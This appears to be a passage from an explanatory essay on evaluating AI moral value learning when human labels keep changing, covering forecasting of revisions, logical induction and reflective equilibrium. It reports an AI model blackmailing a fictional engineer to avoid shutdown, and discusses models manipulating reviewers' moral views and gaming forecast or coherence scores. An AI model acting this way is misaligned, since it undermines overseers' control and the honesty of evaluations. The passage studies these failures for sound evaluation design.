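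It is even harder to tell whether people will ever stop revising the label. The encyclopedia gives a theorem about when a method can reliably settle a question, which means reaching the right answer and staying there whatever is observed. This is possible only if each candidate answer amounts to a list of refutable claims joined by "or". "The label will settle" meets this condition because it means no revisions after the first year, or none after the second, and so on, but "The label will keep changing forever" can't be broken up in this way.

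In the worst case, people leave the label alone until the testers conclude that it has settled. The testers must conclude this eventually, because otherwise they would be wrong if the label never changed again. People then revise the label every year until the testers conclude that it will keep changing, then leave it alone again, and so on. The label never settles, but the testers repeatedly conclude that it has. So even with an unlimited record of Oona's opinions, we might not be able to tell whether her view of the surfer ever settles.

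A known limit on the number of revisions would change this. If people could revise a label at most twice and had already done so, everyone would know that the label was final. If people could make at most 60 revisions to a set of 1,000 labels and had made 50, no more than 1% of the labels could still change. Some sciences have such limits. Particle physicists look for conservation laws that explain why certain reactions never happen, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method for finding these laws that needs at most one change of theory for each known particle. That limit comes from the logic of conservation laws, and nothing comparable limits how many good moral arguments people may still think of.

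Testers can still find some mistakes from a finite record. If a yes-or-no question has one right answer throughout, a label that goes from yes to no and back to yes must have moved away from the right answer once. Learning theorists call a change away from the right answer regressive. If 30 of 1,000 labels have gone back and forth, 30 of those 60 changes were regressive, though testers can't tell which. A low count is not very reassuring, because people who never reconsider their answers would also have one.

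### Revisions that become rarer

Suppose people revise 8% of a benchmark's judgements in the first round of reflection, 4% in the second and 2% in the third. If the share keeps halving, later rounds will revise 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, changing at most another 2% of the judgements in total. A model that matches 90% of the current labels will then end up matching between 88% and 92% of the revised labels.

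More generally, if the last round revised a share x of the judgements, and each round revises r times as many as the one before, the total still to come is

x·r / (1 − r).

With x = 2% and r = 0.5, this gives 2%. If r rises to 0.8 from the next round onwards, it gives 8%, and if every later round revises 2%, the total has no limit. Three rounds are not enough to tell which of these will happen.

It is not enough for revisions to keep getting rarer, either. A record of 8%, 4% and 2.7% looks nearly as good as the first one, but it also fits a rule where each round revises 8% divided by the round number. Under that rule, revisions keep getting rarer, but their total grows without limit. Rounds 4 to 43 would add another 20%.

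Revisions may have become rarer because reviewers have corrected most of their mistakes, or because the same people have been hearing the same arguments again. In the second case, one new argument about animals could reverse a whole block of labels, even after many rounds with few revisions. Testers should report what was new in each round. A 1% revision rate is much better evidence of stability if reviewers heard ten unfamiliar arguments than if they heard none.

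### Forecasting the next round

Testers can ask a model to predict revisions to moral judgements without waiting for those revisions to stop. Before each review, the model estimates the probability that reviewers will change each judgement, and testers later compare these estimates with the reviewers' decisions. Because the review hasn't happened yet when the model makes its predictions, the results can't have leaked into its training data, as they can when testers split old texts by date.

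Testers would first check calibration, which means that about 10% of the judgements given a 10% chance of changing should change, about 30% of those given a 30% chance should, and so on. Suppose a model gives 200 judgements a 10% chance of changing, and 40 change instead of the expected 20. If the judgements change independently and the 10% forecast is right, 40 or more would change less than once in 50,000 tries, so this model seems to have badly underestimated how unsettled people's views are.

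But moral judgements often change together. If the 200 judgements come in ten blocks of 20, and reviewers change either a whole block or none of it, 40 changes mean only two blocks changed. Two or more blocks would change 26% of the time even if the 10% forecast was exactly right. Testers would need several rounds, or many unrelated topics, before they could blame the model.

A model can also easily be well calibrated without being able to tell settled judgements from doubtful ones. If reviewers usually change a tenth of their judgements, a model that gives every judgement a 10% chance of being changed is well calibrated. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a change counts as 1 and no change as 0. Lower scores are better. If 20 of 200 judgements change, the model that always predicts 10% scores 0.09. Another model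 gives 20 of the judgements a 55% chance, and 11 of them change. It gives the other 180 a 5% chance, and 9 of them change. This model is also well calibrated, but it scores 0.068 because it identified many of the doubtful judgements in advance.

Forecasts can also help explain why a model disagrees with a whole block of labels, which accuracy on current labels can't do. The disagreement may reflect something that people will later accept, or the model may just be wrong. If the model predicts that reviewers will adopt its view after hearing a particular argument, and they do, the first explanation becomes more likely. This is evidence that the model can predict how people's views will change, but it doesn't show whether the later views are better.

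### What a model expects to think later

A model can also forecast its own opinions, and the average of these forecasts must equal its current opinion. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to the claim that it is wrong to lie to a dying patient. It can coherently expect the next argument to raise this to 90% or lower it to 50%, with equal chances, because those average 70%. But if it expects to be at 80% on average, it already expects the argument to favour the claim, and it should be at 80% now.

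*Martingale Score* (2025) turns this condition into a test that needs no labels, by measuring how well a model's starting belief predicts which way that belief will move. Suppose a model reasons about 100 claims it is 70% sure of and ends up 78% sure on average, then reasons about 100 claims it is 30% sure of and ends up 22% sure on average. The starting belief then predicts whether the model's confidence will rise or fall. The paper calls this belief entrenchment, whether the model reasons alone or debates a copy of itself.

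A model whose beliefs never change will pass this test, so passing does not show that the model learns anything. The test also applies only to the model's own beliefs. A model can coherently predict that students will become more critical of factory farming after a one-sided lesson, if it doubts that the lesson will give them good reasons. But if it expects the students' new view to be right, it should already hold that view.

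People also often change their moral views without observing anything new. Oona worked out what her principles implied and decided which to keep, but she learned no new facts about the surfer. Ordinary probability theory can't describe this well because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) develops a theory for reasoners who haven't yet worked out all of those consequences. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π should give about a 10% probability to its being a 7, even though the digit is already fixed.

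Logical induction, a theory by Garrabrant and colleagues, treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every share, while a separate program slowly proves more statements. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such reasoners exist. Their prices must eventually settle, because if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever.

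Two of their theorems suggest ways to check value learning step by step. The first is that, in the long run, a logical inductor's probability for a statement matches the probability it expects to give later. This extends the earlier condition to changes that come from thinking. But a reasoner could meet this condition and still have no faith in its future judgement. Suppose it gives a statement a probability of 50% and is certain that it will later give 0% if the statement is true and 100% if it is false. Its expected later probability is still 50%, which matches its current one.

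The second theorem rules this out. If a logical inductor learns that it will later be more than 95% sure of something, it should be at least 95% sure now, even if it had thought the claim unlikely. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer paper, uses this example and explains an exception for statements about the reasoner's own future probabilities. Testers could ask a model or a person a similar question, "If you knew that you would be convinced after hearing all the arguments, how likely would you think the claim is now?" A model that answers 50% does not trust its own reflection, and testers should find out why.

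The theorems don't carry over to ethics, because they rely on proofs being permanent. The program in the theory only adds statements to its list and never removes them, so traders know that a share in a proved statement is worth $1. Under wide reflective equilibrium, people may later withdraw any moral verdict, so nobody could pay out on "the state owes the surfer a good life". Traders could bet on the next review instead, but the prices would then forecast that review, not the endpoint.

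The guarantees also hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and that they have only weak bounds on how fast it improves. A reasoner could fail both checks for its first thousand rounds and still be a logical inductor, so testers can't use the theory to work out how well a model should do by next year.

### How people changed their minds

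A forecast can be accurate whether people change their minds for good reasons or bad ones. Suppose a review panel hears about factory farming only from the meat industry. A model that has learned how the panel works, including this flaw, may get an excellent Brier score for predicting the panel's revisions. Testers therefore need to check the review process as well as the forecast.

The philosopher Matthew Brophy makes a broader case for this in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, arguing that agreement with people's verdicts is not enough to justify a model's values and that we should also judge the process that produced them. He points to a test in May 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, although the usual training had made it harmless in ordinary conversations. Brophy suggests tracking how carefully developers filter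 the judgements they train on, how many disciplines they draw on, and how closely a reward model (a program that stands in for human raters during training) predicts new human ratings. He only sketches these measures and does not say what would count as a pass.

A simpler check is whether each change had a good reason. Reviewers write down what changed their minds, and other people, who don't know which way the verdict moved, judge whether the reason is true and relevant. "I hadn't realised that the friend was infectious" would pass, but "Everyone else on the panel had changed" would not. Since people are often wrong about why they changed their minds, testers shouldn't rely on this check alone.

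Testers can also check whether a change in judgement lasts once reviewers have read the other side's best reply. Suppose 100 reviewers decide that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong after reading an article against it, and 70 change back after reading a good response. Changing the label would be premature. A better test randomises the order, so that half of the reviewers read the case against meat first and half read it last. If 40% of the first group and 60% of the second end up condemning it, the order alone accounts for the 20-point difference. Testers can see that something is wrong without knowing the right verdict, because the order of the arguments has no bearing on which side is right.

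This works only if both sides have good advocates. An 1850 debate about slavery between two slave owners could easily have passed the test.

### Models that influence their judges

The model under test can also bias the review by changing the reviewers' moral views. In the first experiment in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with either the duty-based model or a utilitarian one. Each model moved people towards its own principles but had no clear effect on how strongly they held the other set. Two weeks later, the shift towards utilitarianism had not clearly weakened.

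If testers had used these people's later verdicts as labels, each model would probably have scored better with the people it had talked to than with the other group. Each model could also have predicted the revisions well, because it had caused them.

People may not notice that this has happened. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one. Yet where the persuasive chatbot argued for severity, their average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 9 and was 4.7 two weeks later. This comparison included only 26 people, but the change was large. If asked, they might well have endorsed their new ratings.

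Testers could measure the model's influence on reviewers by randomly assigning half of them to work without it. If 40 of 200 labels change among reviewers who use the model and 20 of 200 change among the rest, the model probably accounts for about half of the changes in the first group. Some of those changes may be improvements. To check, testers could present the model's arguments, without naming their source, together with the best replies to people who had heard neither.

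Developers should also avoid rewarding a model for accurate forecasts about people it can talk to, because the model could improve its score by talking them into what it predicted instead of by understanding them better.

### Good steps towards a bad conclusion

Even if every round passes all these checks, people may still end up with views that none of them would have accepted at the start.

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discusses a famous example in *Integral versus differential ethics*. Imagine a population of very happy people. Adding more people who are happy, but less so, seems to make things better. Sharing happiness more equally seems at least not to make things worse. But if we repeat these two steps often enough, we reach an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and we have to call it better than the world we started with. Derek Parfit called this the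 repugnant conclusion.

Armstrong calls it "differential" reasoning when someone accepts the conclusion because each step seems right, and "integral" reasoning when they reject at least one step because the conclusion is so implausible. In *Integral vs differential ethics, continued*, he adds a version with trillions of steps and a worse conclusion, that we can improve the world by creating trillions of people in constant agony, so long as we also create enough happy ones.

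Testers who check only one round at a time can miss small errors that add up. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that 100 steps are all right is only 37%. Similarly, a rule that no round may revise more than 2% of the labels still allows 40% of them to change in 20 rounds. Testers should therefore compare the current labels with the original ones as well as with the previous round's. They could also describe the whole change to people who took no part in the reflection and ask what they think of it.

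The steps may still have been right even if these people are horrified. Kant's neighbours would probably have been horrified by modern marriage and would have needed a lot of argument to see its merits. One reader of Armstrong's post points out that this is an ordinary problem for reflective equilibrium, since we have to give up either a step or our objection to the conclusion. The horror is still a good reason to go back over the steps, and Armstrong thinks philosophers do this too rarely because single steps are much easier to analyse.

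### Revisability and false convergence

Although revision can go wrong in many ways, Brophy argues against fixing a model's values permanently. No list of principles covers every new situation, somebody has to interpret the principles, and a model under rigid rules may learn to follow their wording but miss their purpose. So when a model following its constitution behaves badly, he thinks developers may retrain the model but should also consider whether the constitution is wrong. He aims for coherence that is "maximal, though never final". In 2025 he complained that companies' constitutions were too static. That is less true now that Anthropic has replaced its own and expects to revise it again.

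Brophy also borrows a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos between progressive research programmes, which make new predictions, and degenerating ones, which only explain away their failures afterwards. Testers could apply this to a constitution by checking how a revised text handles the next 100 difficult cases. If the new wording leads to acceptable answers in most of them, the developers have probably found a better principle. If each failure needs its own extra clause, they are overfitting.

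Armstrong is more worried about where revision stops. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, he observes that someone seeking reflective equilibrium stops once her morality is consistent and she no longer wants to change it. This rule doesn't depend on the values she started from, so Kelly and McGrath's random killer could meet it as easily as anyone else.

He also thinks that errors tend to make the process stop too early. Suppose someone wants both to preserve human cultures and to protect individual freedom. Dropping one of these values is much easier than balancing them. Once she has dropped one, the conflict is gone, and nothing in her remaining values is likely to make her take it up again. Mistakes that lead into a stable position therefore tend to last, although those that lead away from one can still be corrected later.

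On this view, a record of 8%, 4% and 2% could be a bad sign. The reviewers might have stopped caring about animals in the first round, and so had fewer conflicts to resolve in the second. Brophy's suggestion that developers could score how well a model's judgements and principles cohere, and train the model to raise that score, has the same problem. A model could raise its score by ignoring a principle, since that removes every conflict involving it. Brophy warns that such scores may oversimplify moral theories and lead to superficial alignment, but he does not discuss this shortcut.

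Armstrong lists four kinds of remedy: reducing the errors along the way, specifying the right values in advance, staying close to the starting point, and learning what bad stopping points look like in order to avoid them. Specifying the right values in advance would require the final labels that we don't have. Staying close to the starting point would have kept Kant's neighbours from losing their good values, but it would also have prevented them from correcting their view of marriage. Reducing errors and avoiding bad stopping points are more promising for testers, who can look for particular faults without knowing where reflection should end.

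For example, testers could list the considerations that affected people's verdicts at the start and check whether each one still does. Oona's verdicts at first depended on desert, rights and a good life for everyone. To test for desert, testers could show her pairs of cases that differ only in how hard somebody worked. If she never gives the two cases different verdicts, desert is no longer part of her morality.

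That may be an improvement. Another of Armstrong's readers mentions someone who applies different moral rules to people of different races and then gives up the distinction, which makes their morality simpler and more consistent. But that person could give good arguments against the distinction. If Oona's judgements no longer took account of what people deserve and she could not say why, testers should show her the original cases again before accepting her new judgements as labels.
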